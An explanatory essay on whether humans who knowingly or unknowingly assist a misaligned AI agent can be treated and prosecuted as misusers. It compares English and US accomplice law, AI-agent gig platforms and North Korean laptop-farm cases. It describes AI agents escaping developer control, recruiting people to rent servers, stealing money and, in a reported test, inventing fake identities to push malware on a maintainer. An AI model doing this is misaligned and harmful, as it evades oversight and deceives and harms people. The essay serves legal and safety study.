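# Treating people who help misaligned AI as misusers: what enforcement gains, and what it leaves unfixed

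## The question, and what an enforcement tool needs in order to work

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence commonly sort them by who means harm. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful end, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing messages. In *misalignment*, an AI system pursues ends that its developer and user did not intend. Governments can use police, prosecutors, sanctions and intelligence services against people who do harm. The remedies for a system with the wrong goals are mostly technical and mostly in the hands of the company that trained it, which can find out why the system behaves as it does, retrain it, restrict it or switch it off.

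Some incidents could be *mixed cases*, in which a misaligned AI system and at least one human helper both contribute to the harm. An official or a company then has to decide how to describe the incident. Calling it misuse directs attention to the helper and to law enforcement tools. Whether that is a good choice depends on what those tools can do in a mixed case and on what happens to the AI system in the meantime.

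### A man who rents servers

Suppose a company builds an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps (browsing, paying, messaging) with little supervision. The agent copies itself to a computer outside the company's network and runs there, aiming to stay in operation, a goal nobody gave it. It needs more computing power, but cloud providers require a name, a bank card and proof of identity. So it writes to Ruben, a freelance systems administrator, explains what it is and where it came from, and offers him a tenth of whatever it earns. Ruben believes it, opens accounts with three providers in his own name, and rents the servers. Two weeks later the agent uses the servers to break into a payroll company and steal money.

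A detective would probably see misuse, because Ruben knowingly supplied the means for a theft, took a cut, and can be found. An engineer at the company would also be right to see misalignment, because the agent had already left before Ruben heard of it, it chose the target, and it would have written to somebody else if he had refused.

Ruben's case fits the category of misuse less closely than it appears to, though. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. Ruben doesn't instruct the agent, which instead makes requests of him. Anyone who classifies his case as misuse is relying on a broader idea, roughly that a person involved has a guilty mind.

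Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) proposes a test that seems to settle such cases, which is to ask whose values the bad outcome satisfies. The outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI system wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. The theft from the payroll company served the agent's aim of staying in operation. Ruben wanted his tenth and may not have cared where it came from. The test therefore suggests misalignment, with some misuse.

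Grace proposed the test mainly to question it. Her example is Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that will plan his business strategy and make the business thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within several hundred years, and he buys one anyway. The systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping a great many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. The strange values belonged to the AI systems, but the outcome came about only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. "They chose it together," Grace writes, and she thinks this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy rather than a corner case.

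Her argument counts against the idea that every outcome flows from one party's values, but it is weaker against the narrower idea that one can identify each party's contribution and deal with it separately. Misuse in this sense can also be far from criminal. Bob bought a legal product for his own firm, and a prosecutor would have nothing to charge him with.

Later writers mostly accept the overlap. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their example, which is close to Ruben's case, is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious actor to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment. They expect that applying the remedies for both will still be useful, and leave remedies specific to the combination to future work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026),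 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat autonomous misalignment and harmful human use as distinct mechanisms that can interact and may need different safeguards. The human contribution can also come first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

### Who the helpers might be

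Ruben knows what kind of AI he is helping. Other helpers would know less or want more, so an enforcement tool that works on one of them may not work on another.

| Helper | What the person knows | In the server case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwitting worker | Nothing that suggests an AI system or a harmful plan | Sets up a server for what looks like a small web shop |
| Paid worker who asks no questions | Enough to be suspicious, and prefers not to find out | Rents servers in his own name for a client who pays double and never appears on a call |
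| Knowing helper | That the client is an AI system outside its developer's control | Ruben |
| Committed supporter | The same, and wants the system to succeed | Rents the servers at her own expense |
| Company insider | How the developer's safeguards work, and has access to them | Lets the agent out in the first place |

Helpers' legal position and their likely response to a threat of prosecution both depend on what they know. A freelancer working for a commission can weigh the risk and decline. Somebody who believes in the cause may not care. Insiders are the only helpers the developer can deal with directly, before the police are involved. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access model weights on their own authority.

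Committed supporters of AI are hard to classify under these definitions. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a scenario from a paper for a British government summit, in which terrorists, or "AI sympathizers" who regard advanced machines as a stage of evolution, give an AI system the goal of self-preservation. The system does what its user intended, so this is ordinary misuse, at least until the system goes further than the user wanted. If a supporter joins an agent that already had the goal, the case is mixed. The two cases could look identical from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users, communities or society, depending on the context. Under that definition, even the system that obeys the supporter could count as misaligned, because it acts against its developer's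 intentions.

As of October 2026, a web search and a news search turn up no publicly documented case of a person knowingly helping a misaligned AI system, but two searches are weak evidence that there are none. The best catalogue of agents behaving badly is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. It lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and METR's summary mentions no human helper. However, the catalogue scores only the agent's overreach and deception, so a helper could easily go unrecorded. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability tests and most of the rest from material that AI companies chose to publish. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

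Another reason to expect few Rubens so far is that an agent that cannot last long on its own has little time to recruit anybody. METR assessed agents in February and March 2026 and judged that a rogue deployment able to survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond their observed abilities. Agents have since done more alarming things. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advisory, notes that apparently no malicious human started that intrusion.

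*Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) relayed the nearest real case in February. An AI agent of unknown ownership published an attack on a software maintainer, apparently to shame him into accepting its changes to a widely used Python library. The maintainer called it a first case of misaligned behaviour in the wild. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The case is misuse if the owner told the agent to do this and misalignment with a careless owner if not, but in neither case did anyone knowingly help a misaligned AI.

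### What a tool built for human crime needs

Prosecution, sanctions and surveillance powers grew up around people and organisations. To work on a mixed case, such a tool needs five things:

1. A legal person to target, meaning a human being or an organisation that a court can charge or a government can list.
2. An offence or a designation. A designation is an official listing of a person or organisation that makes dealing with it unlawful.
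3. A mental element, which is the knowledge, intent or recklessness that the offence requires (lawyers call it *mens rea*).
4. Evidence within reach of the investigators.
5. Leverage over the outcome: acting against the target has to change what happens next.

Ruben is a legal person and the agent is not. As *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, puts it, "You can't prosecute software." So every tool of this kind has to target somebody connected to the agent. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, says that criminal law has traditionally prosecuted a technology's operator, and that this approach is harder to apply when AI systems act on their own. In Ruben's case, the developer no longer runs the agent, and Ruben pays for its machines without directing it, so it is hard to say that the agent has an operator at all.

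Renting a server is legal. It could be criminal here only because of its connection to the break-in, and the law on helping with crimes normally assumes that somebody other than the helper committed one. It is legally unclear whether an AI system can count as the one who committed the crime, and this problem affects hired workers of every sort.

*Artificial Guilt?* states that criminal liability generally needs both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. Ruben knew that his client was an AI system on the run, but he may not have known that it would rob a payroll company. A prosecutor would have to argue about how far knowing that it was on the run amounts to knowing what it would do. A culpable state of mind would be even harder to establish for the company behind the agent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking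 companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), thinks that an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Some offences require less than intent, however. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) cites a provision with a recklessness standard in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. It argues that a company could face exposure under this provision if it deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a network connection open.

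There is plenty of evidence against Ruben, including invoices, identity checks and the messages in which the agent explained itself. Evidence about the agent is harder to get. To show that no hidden person was giving it orders, investigators need its instructions and logs. METR found that none of its 44 incidents involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is reassuring about agents on a company's own systems, but the company's monitors no longer cover the agent once it moves to Ruben's rented servers.

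A prosecutor could have all of this and still change very little. Arresting Ruben takes three accounts away from the agent. How much that matters depends on how easily it finds a replacement, and there are many other freelancers. Deterrence is the better argument for prosecuting him. Other freelancers would read about Ruben and refuse the next offer, and if runaway agents depend on people for identity checks and bank accounts, a general fear of prison could hamper them considerably. But neither that fear nor Ruben's sentence would change the agent's goal, or the training it shares with any other copies of the model.

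### What the label does

Legal powers depend on the wording of statutes. A judge trying Ruben would ask whether he did what a particular section forbids, with the state of mind it requires, not whether his conduct was misuse in AI researchers' sense of the word. Calling his case misuse affects which agency or team takes it and whom that team looks at, but it does not create an offence or give an investigator a warrant.

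In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section "Protection Against Criminal Actors" directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. The law firm Linklaters observes that the order creates no new offences. It changes which cases prosecutors take up first. Whether Ruben "utilizes AI" is debatable, since the agent was using him, but he plainly fits that description better than the company does.

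The FBI's director, Kash Patel, drew a similar line before Congress in September, the Los Angeles Times reported. Asked about models that had hacked into other organisations, he said that "on a resource basis" the bureau should go after people who created such models intending to commit a crime. That would mostly exclude companies whose agents misbehaved in testing, because of how the bureau chooses to use its resources. Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section in the Los Angeles US attorney's office, told the same reporter that the Justice Department has statutes it can use at its discretion against a company that tests its agents recklessly. So the powers may well exist, and how a case is described influences whether anyone uses them. Incident-reporting laws and companies' safety policies also help sort these cases, using their own definitions.

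This bears on the first of two claims about the misuse label, that it brings better tools. The label adds no powers, so the claim must mean that it leads enforcers to use existing ones sooner, or against people whom nobody would otherwise have pursued. That could help a lot, or not at all if one of the five requirements is missing.

The second claim is that the label diverts effort from addressing the AI system's own goals. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave an early version of this worry, arguing that thinking of risks as misuse or accident focuses attention on the last step before the harm, and so favours measures such as punishing culpable individuals over changes earlier in the chain. They were concerned with competitive pressures and incentives, but the argument also applies to a model's training, which comes earlier in the chain than Ruben.

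The claim that the misuser label diverts effort from fixing models is harder to show than to assert, because the detective who arrests Ruben would not otherwise be retraining a model. For the claim to hold, the label has to use up something that both enforcement and work on the model need, such as a company's safety staff, a regulator's attention or the political pressure that follows an incident. The competing demands are most concrete at the company. Shah and colleagues' measures against misuse include teaching models to refuse harmful requests, vetting users and restricting the accounts of people who set off alarms. None of these would have affected Ruben, who never used the company's service. Their measures against misalignment start with better oversight in training and go on to treating the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on its access. Those might have stopped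 the agent before it wrote to him. The two sets of remedies can even conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that success in making very capable systems pursue human goals may itself create severe risks of misuse, because some people's goals are bad.

Some scientists have the opposite worry, that talk of misalignment excuses the people responsible. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that describing an AI as "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made an incident possible. She has in mind the people who build agents to find software exploits and then place them in flawed or permissive environments. Fortune (2026) reported a similar complaint from the neuroscientist Anil Seth about language that makes control even harder. Prosecuting Ruben would not meet Mitchell's objection. It would hold a human responsible, but not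 one of the people she means, since he had no part in deciding how the company built or contained its agent.

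## AI agents that hire people: can the helper be prosecuted?

An AI agent that needs a human helper can post a job instead of writing to freelancers one at a time. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents, or people, offer paid tasks to human workers. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. An agent connects through an interface built for software, searches profiles by place and skill, and posts a task with a price and a requirement for proof of completion. The site holds the payment until the client approves. By its own count, it has more than 787,000 profiles.

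Much of the hiring of people by AI agents began as a joke. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described an AI called Symbient that offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowd with a sign saying an AI had paid them, and concluded that the platform was probably a gimmick. An Ars Technica reporter worked on the platform for two days and earned nothing.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had been posted through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. Some tasks were plainly abusive, such as creating accounts in bulk or impersonating someone, and the median price was $25 per worker. The researchers attributed the abuse mostly to humans who intended it. They call hiring by misaligned agents only "partially observed".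 An account named "Cursor Agent" had posted pieces of a larger job in a pattern that looked automated, but they could not rule out that a person had posted them.

The finding most useful to a prosecutor is that workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring. The site's records marked 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Contract law has a similar problem. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an agent is not a legal person, so the worker's contract must be with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform, and it is unclear which.

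Agents can also seek help without paying for it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking exercises 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations outside the exercise, across 10 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes go in, then invented several identities to press one of them to accept its change.

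SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent argued with him, then used a second account to defend the first. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in isolation. The maintainer refused the change.

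AISI had given the agent the goal of solving the exercise, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI adds that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, and that it is unclear how far the agent thought the scenario was fictional.

If the maintainer had given in and granted the approval the attack needed, he would have helped it without committing a crime, because he would have thought he was accepting an ordinary improvement. Treating the case as misuse would have given the police nobody on his side to charge. In the actual case, AISI said it would tighten its network controls and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an alignment assessment calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

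### Krook's count

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who would be responsible for a crime that an AI agent organises through hired people. He works mainly from English law and considers five scenarios: a misaligned agent, a user who breaks the safeguards to commit a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents that recruit other agents. In each, he examines the responsibility of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker.

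In the misaligned scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent builds an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to set up a company and organise meetings. When the user comes back, he is shocked, because he never meant to organise a crime. Krook assesses the four actors like this:

| Actor | Act | Mental element | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
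| User | Gives the agent a task | None | No |
| AI agent | Commits or coordinates the crime | Not applicable | No |
| Developer | Built the agent | None | No |
| Human worker | Assists in the crime | Depends on what the worker knows | Depends on what the worker knows |

The conclusion that the developer can't be prosecuted is open to argument, as the debate over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face shows. But on Krook's analysis, the worker is the only person who could be prosecuted, and may well be the person who knows least.

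A hired worker who is used to carry out a crime without knowing the facts that make it one is an *innocent agent*. The classic English case is *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court held Saunders guilty of murder. An AI agent could put hired people in the wife's position by splitting a plan among them. In Krook's example, one worker buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage, find out where a big sporting event is and buy tickets to it. Each task is legal, and none of the workers can tell that they are helping to prepare a terrorist attack.

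Innocent agency usually leaves somebody to convict, because it passes responsibility to whoever arranged the crime. In Saunders's case, the wife unknowingly gave her daughter a poisoned apple, and Saunders, who had poisoned it, was convicted of murder. A worker who unknowingly carries out a crime for a misaligned AI has the same defence as the wife, but the arranger is software, so there is no person to convict as the arranger.

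Of twenty combinations of scenario and actor, Krook finds clear liability in one (the user who deliberately orders a crime), liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeated these figures.

Krook's totals depend on how his entries are grouped, and they are weak evidence of how often a crime would go unpunished. The entries are one yes, eight that depend on somebody's state of mind, eight noes, and three marked "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They match his totals if the two "unlikely" entries are grouped with the eight that depend on state of mind and the "very unlikely" one with the noes. Five of the noes are for the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, so they would remain even if someone were convicted of every crime. In the scenario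 with the criminal user, for example, the agent is not liable but the user is. The table for the misaligned agent is better evidence of a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person or company meets the conditions for liability.

### Where English law has moved on

Krook relies on superseded law in two places. One makes it look too easy to convict people and the other too hard.

Krook considers a user who orders one crime and gets a worse one. He writes that the user's liability depends on whether the user foresaw the worse crime as possible, citing *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1984 decision of the Privy Council (a London court that hears appeals from some overseas jurisdictions). The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. It held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foresight is evidence from which a jury may infer that intention. Krook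 gives the intention test earlier in the paper, so the two passages conflict.

After *Jogee*, a prosecutor would have to prove that Ruben intended to help with theft, not just that he thought his client might turn to it. His tenth of the earnings would help the prosecution, since a jury could infer from it that he wanted the thefts to succeed. He would not have to know about the payroll company in particular. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided a car to a pub for a terrorist attack without knowing what form the attack would take.

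A more basic difficulty concerns Krook's claim that a court can convict a helper even if the *principal offender*, the person who commits the offence that others assist, is never found guilty. This is true when the principal is a human who got away, and sometimes when the principal had no guilty mind. In *R v Millward* (1994), an employer sent a worker onto the road with a badly maintained tractor and trailer, and the trailer came loose and killed somebody. The worker was not guilty, but the Court of Appeal upheld the employer's conviction for procuring the offence because the worker had done the forbidden act.

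In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians. The magistrates found that the driver had not driven carelessly, and the High Court quashed the conductor's conviction for aiding him because there was no careless driving to aid. A helper's guilt therefore depends on somebody having done the forbidden act. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main British statute against hacking, describes offences that "a person" commits, and no English court has decided whether something an AI system does on its own can count as one of them. If it can't, Ruben is in the conductor's position. *Millward* would not help the prosecution, because the employer in that case brought about the act, whereas Ruben only made it easier.

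Krook's other error makes the gap look wider than it is. He writes that helpers, apart from those who encourage, are liable only if the crime goes ahead, and he cites a 2006 report by the Law Commission, the body that proposes reforms to English law. That report recommended changing the rule, and Parliament did so in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Since October 2008, helpers in England and Wales can be liable even if the crime never takes place. It is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while intending to assist it (section 44), or while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it (section 45). Section 46 covers a helper who believes that one of several crimes will follow without knowing which.

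The section 46 offence suits Ruben's case much better than the older law on accomplices. If he believed his client was going to steal from somebody, he could have committed it when he handed over the servers, two weeks before the break-in. Suspicion would not be enough, so a worker who asks no questions may escape liability.

When the main crime requires a particular state of mind, section 47 of the Act lets the prosecution rely on the helper's rather than the AI system's. The test is whether he would have had the necessary fault if he had done the act himself. A court could apply this test to an AI's break-in without deciding whether software can intend anything. It would still have to decide whether a break-in that no person carries out is an "offence" at all. No court has decided that, and a defence lawyer would raise it first.

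The Act's test is what the helper believes. A worker who wrongly thinks a human thief is behind the account believes he is assisting an ordinary theft, which the wording easily covers. Oddly, Ruben has a better legal argument against liability because he knows an AI is behind the account.

An English court came closest to treating an AI as a partner in crime in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. A companion chatbot had encouraged him. According to Help Net Security, the sentencing judge accepted that the chatbot had an influence but found that Chail intended to kill before the chatbot influenced him. Krook says the judge did not decide whether the AI itself was culpable. Scholars of international criminal law have addressed the question more directly because of autonomous weapons. In *Modes of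 Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) reports that the dominant view among them rejects criminal responsibility for AI. He adds that every existing form of liability requires a mental element.

### Ruben in an American court

If Ruben lives in the United States, a federal prosecutor would first consider section 2(a) of Title 18 of the US Code, which punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence as if they had committed it.

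A helper can be convicted of aiding an offence only if someone committed it. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), a company executive had paid for a federal tax official's holidays. A jury acquitted the official of some of the charges, and the executive argued that he therefore couldn't be convicted of aiding those offences. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a separate jury could reach its own view of the evidence. But the prosecution still had to prove at the executive's trial that the official had committed the offences. In Ruben's case, the prosecution would have to prove that someone committed computer intrusion, and the only candidate is the agent.

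Whether the agent could fill that role depends on the wording of the statute. Federal criminal statutes mostly begin with "whoever", which by default covers individuals, companies and other associations. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines "person" more broadly, ending with the words "legal or other entity". A prosecutor could argue that an autonomous agent is an "other entity". The defence would answer that everything else the definition lists is a human being or an organisation of human beings, and that Congress did not have software in mind. The defence's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the question.

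Even if the agent could be the principal, Ruben's knowledge would be in dispute. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if he intended the whole crime charged and knew about its elements early enough to walk away. Ruben had not heard of the payroll company when he rented the servers. If the agent told him about the break-in afterwards and he kept paying for the servers, the prosecution would have a stronger case over any later thefts. The Court expressly did not decide whether someone who merely facilitates a crime, such as a gun dealer who knows what his customer plans but doesn't care, can be convicted of aiding it.

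The lawyers' guide *Artificial Guilt?* compares two prosecutions that help to place Ruben on this scale. The Justice Department charged FedEx over its deliveries for illegal online pharmacies after officials had repeatedly warned the company, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like any other customer. A jury convicted managers of Backpage, a site that carried prostitution advertisements, after evidence that staff had edited the advertisements and coached customers on getting past moderation. The cloud companies that rented machines to Ruben resemble FedEx. Ruben is closer to Backpage, because he arranged accounts for one client that he knew could not open them, and he took a share. The comparison is limited because both prosecutions involved human criminals among the customers.

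Section 2(b) offers a way to prosecute a helper when there is no guilty principal. It punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he or another person did it directly. Prosecutors use it against people who work through innocent intermediaries, such as a fraudster who has an honest clerk submit a false claim. Nothing in the wording requires the intermediary to be human. It fits a user who tells an agent to rob a company, although a prosecutor could simply treat the agent as that user's tool. It might also fit a committed supporter who chooses the target and asks the agent to attack it.

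Section 2(b) fits Ruben badly, because it is for people who use others to commit a crime, and here the agent used him. No court has decided whether an AI system can be the intermediary, or whether supplying a computer "causes" what an autonomous agent does with it.

The remaining route is a conspiracy charge. The general federal statute, section 371 of Title 18, applies when "two or more persons" conspire. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that a defendant cannot conspire with a government informer who secretly intends to thwart the plan, because there is no real agreement. An AI agent, unlike the informer, goes through with the plan, but it is not a person. Making AI systems legal persons might not solve this. In *R v McDonnell* (1966), an English judge held that a director who alone ran a company could not conspire with it, although the law treats a company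 as a person, because conspiracy needs two minds. No court has decided whether an AI system has the necessary kind of mind.

Many American states take a looser view and require only that the defendant believed he was agreeing with another person to commit a crime. That covers a worker who thinks he has joined a human gang, but not Ruben, who knows his partner is software. If Ruben brings in a friend to open more accounts, however, their agreement to deceive the providers is an ordinary conspiracy between two people.

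### Crimes that need no partner

Prosecutors can avoid most of this by charging what the helper did himself. The main federal offences are these:

| Offence | What the helper would have to do | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wire or bank fraud | Lie to a cloud provider or a bank about something important in order to get its property | Using his own name is not a lie |
| Identity fraud | Use or pass on another person's identity without authority | Ruben used his own |
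| Money laundering | Move money that he knows to be criminal proceeds, in order to hide it or finance more crime | There must have been an underlying crime |
| Receiving stolen money | Take a share of $5,000 or more that has crossed a state or national border, knowing it to be stolen | He may not know where it came from |
| Unauthorised access | Enter a computer system without permission, or traffic in passwords to it | Lending a server that he lawfully rents is neither |
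| Theft of trade secrets | As a company insider, copy the model's weights for somebody else's economic benefit | An AI system may not count as "somebody else" |

Fraud is probably the most useful of these. If a provider's form asks who will use the account and Ruben answers that he will, he has made a false statement himself, whether his client is a person or an AI. Paying the full rent would not be a defense, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that wire fraud does not require an intent to cause the victim financial loss. He might still argue that the lie was immaterial because the provider would have rented to him anyway, or that computing time is a service rather than property.

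Money laundering is harder to charge. The helper needs no guilty partner in moving the money, but the money has to be the proceeds of a crime. If an AI system cannot commit a crime, then arguably the payroll company's money did not come from one, even though it was stolen in the everyday sense. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 has the same difficulty, because it defines criminal property by reference to conduct that amounts to an offence, although the prosecution only has to prove that the helper suspected the money's origin. A judge would be reluctant to let a launderer go on this argument. Still, the safest laundering charge is one in which a person, perhaps the helper himself, obtained the money by fraud.

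A government can also make it an offence in itself to deal with a listed party. The sanctions against the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash tested this approach.

The misuse label fits helpers who lie to a bank or a provider, use someone else's identity or knowingly handle stolen money. Police know how to investigate those offences, and fraud and identity offences do not depend on what an AI system is. The tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman suggest that some of the help an agent would want is of this kind, since agents need accounts and identities that they cannot get themselves. A worker who asks no questions is also at risk, because American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out.

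If Ruben answered every form honestly and didn't learn about the break-in before it happened, the label "misuser" is a poor guide to his legal position. He knowingly helped a runaway AI, which is the conduct that worries people, but he may have committed no crime in the United States. In England, his liability depends on what he believed and on a question about the 2007 Act that no court has answered. An unwitting worker has done nothing that can be prosecuted anywhere, and investigators who start by assuming misuse could do some harm. Krook observes that when the user is unknown, the worker may be the only identifiable human, which would give the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. He also notes that the worker may have messages in which the agent explains that it has departed from its user's instructions. A worker who is treated as a suspect from the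 first day has good reason to delete those messages.

Krook would extend the law to workers, with strict liability (liability without proof of a guilty mind) for risks that are common knowledge. That would close part of the gap in the law, but someone who takes a $25 task on a site that marks nearly every client as human can do little to avoid the risk, and the threat of punishment would mainly make honest workers nervous.

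The platform can see every task and is easy to find. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks by hand, so the result overstates how well the rules work, and a capable agent would soon learn to word its requests more carefully. Even so, enforcing a duty on platforms to screen tasks and identify the owner of each account would not require proof of what a worker knew, though it would not help when an agent writes to Ruben directly.

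## North Korean remote workers: policing local helpers when the organiser is out of reach

North Korea has thousands of programmers who work remotely for foreign companies under other people's names. An American company, for example, thinks it has hired an engineer in Arizona and mails a laptop there. Someone at the address plugs it in and installs software that lets a North Korean, often in China, operate it from abroad. The company sees an American internet connection and pays wages into an American bank account, and the person in Arizona sends most of the money on. Police call a home full of these machines a *laptop farm* and the person who runs it a *facilitator*. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90% of what the workers earn, according to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*.

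American police can rarely reach the organisers, so they have gone after the facilitators. This might work because the workers need somebody in the United States to receive an employer's hardware, get past location checks and satisfy identity verification, according to CrowdStrike, a security company that helps the FBI track the scheme (Help Net Security, *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026). An AI agent trying to rent servers has similar difficulties, which is why Ruben was useful to it.

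### The Chapman prosecution

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. Her case came to light when an employer complained to the FBI about a remote worker's suspicious behaviour, according to an interview in the Ponemon Sullivan Report (2025) with the Wall Street Journal reporter who covered it. In October 2023, agents searched the house and took more than 90 laptops. Chapman had labelled each one with the company that owned it and the identity its user had assumed.

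The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she also posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities the workers had stolen, received wages in her own accounts and transferred money overseas. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and two foreign ones, and brought in more than $17 million.

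In February 2025 Chapman pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. That July the judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans. She also had to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, Fortune (2025) reported. That is about 1% of what the scheme earned.

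Two of the three charges were for conspiracy, and the scheme had plenty of human conspirators. If the remote workers had been AI agents, prosecutors would probably have had to charge Chapman with the fraud and the laundering themselves. That would not have been very hard, because she had lied to employers and forged cheques herself. The maximum penalties would have been the same. Her case is a good precedent for prosecuting helpers who lie, but not for prosecuting an honest helper like Ruben.

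A facilitator can also be convicted without knowing who the organiser is. Three men in Georgia pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in November 2025, after lending their identities to remote workers and hosting their laptops. In its announcement, the Justice Department said the men knew the workers were outside the United States, but did not claim they knew the workers were North Korean. Someone who believed he was fronting for a Chinese freelancer would deceive the employer just as much, and presumably so would someone fronting for an AI.

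A facilitator who keeps one laptop plugged in for a stranger can more plausibly claim he didn't know anything was wrong than one who hosts dozens. Fox 4's *FBI raids Texas 'laptop farms' helping North Korea fund nuclear weapons* reported that Ryan Raybould, the US attorney for northern Texas, dismissed the idea that somebody hosting 30 or 40 laptops could plead ignorance as "completely gobbledygook".

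### What the raids and sentences achieved

Kejia Wang of New Jersey received the longest sentence among these cases, 108 months, in April 2026. His associate Zhenxing Wang received 92 months. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how their network operated from about 2021 until October 2024. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice to discuss the scheme and supervised at least five other facilitators, who together hosted hundreds of computers. The two men set up shell companies to make the workers look like employees of real American businesses.

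Smaller operators received shorter sentences. Matthew Knoot of Nashville and Erick Prince of New York got 18 months each. Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026) counted them as the seventh and eighth American laptop farmers convicted in five months.

In September 2026 the FBI changed its approach. Agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in five days and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices, but arrested none of the facilitators. Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's cyber division, told Volz (*FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*) that agents had warned the hosts they could face criminal penalties if they continued. The bureau took this approach partly because it wanted to break up the network quickly instead of waiting for prosecutors to file charges. Fox 4 reported that indictments of the facilitators should follow.

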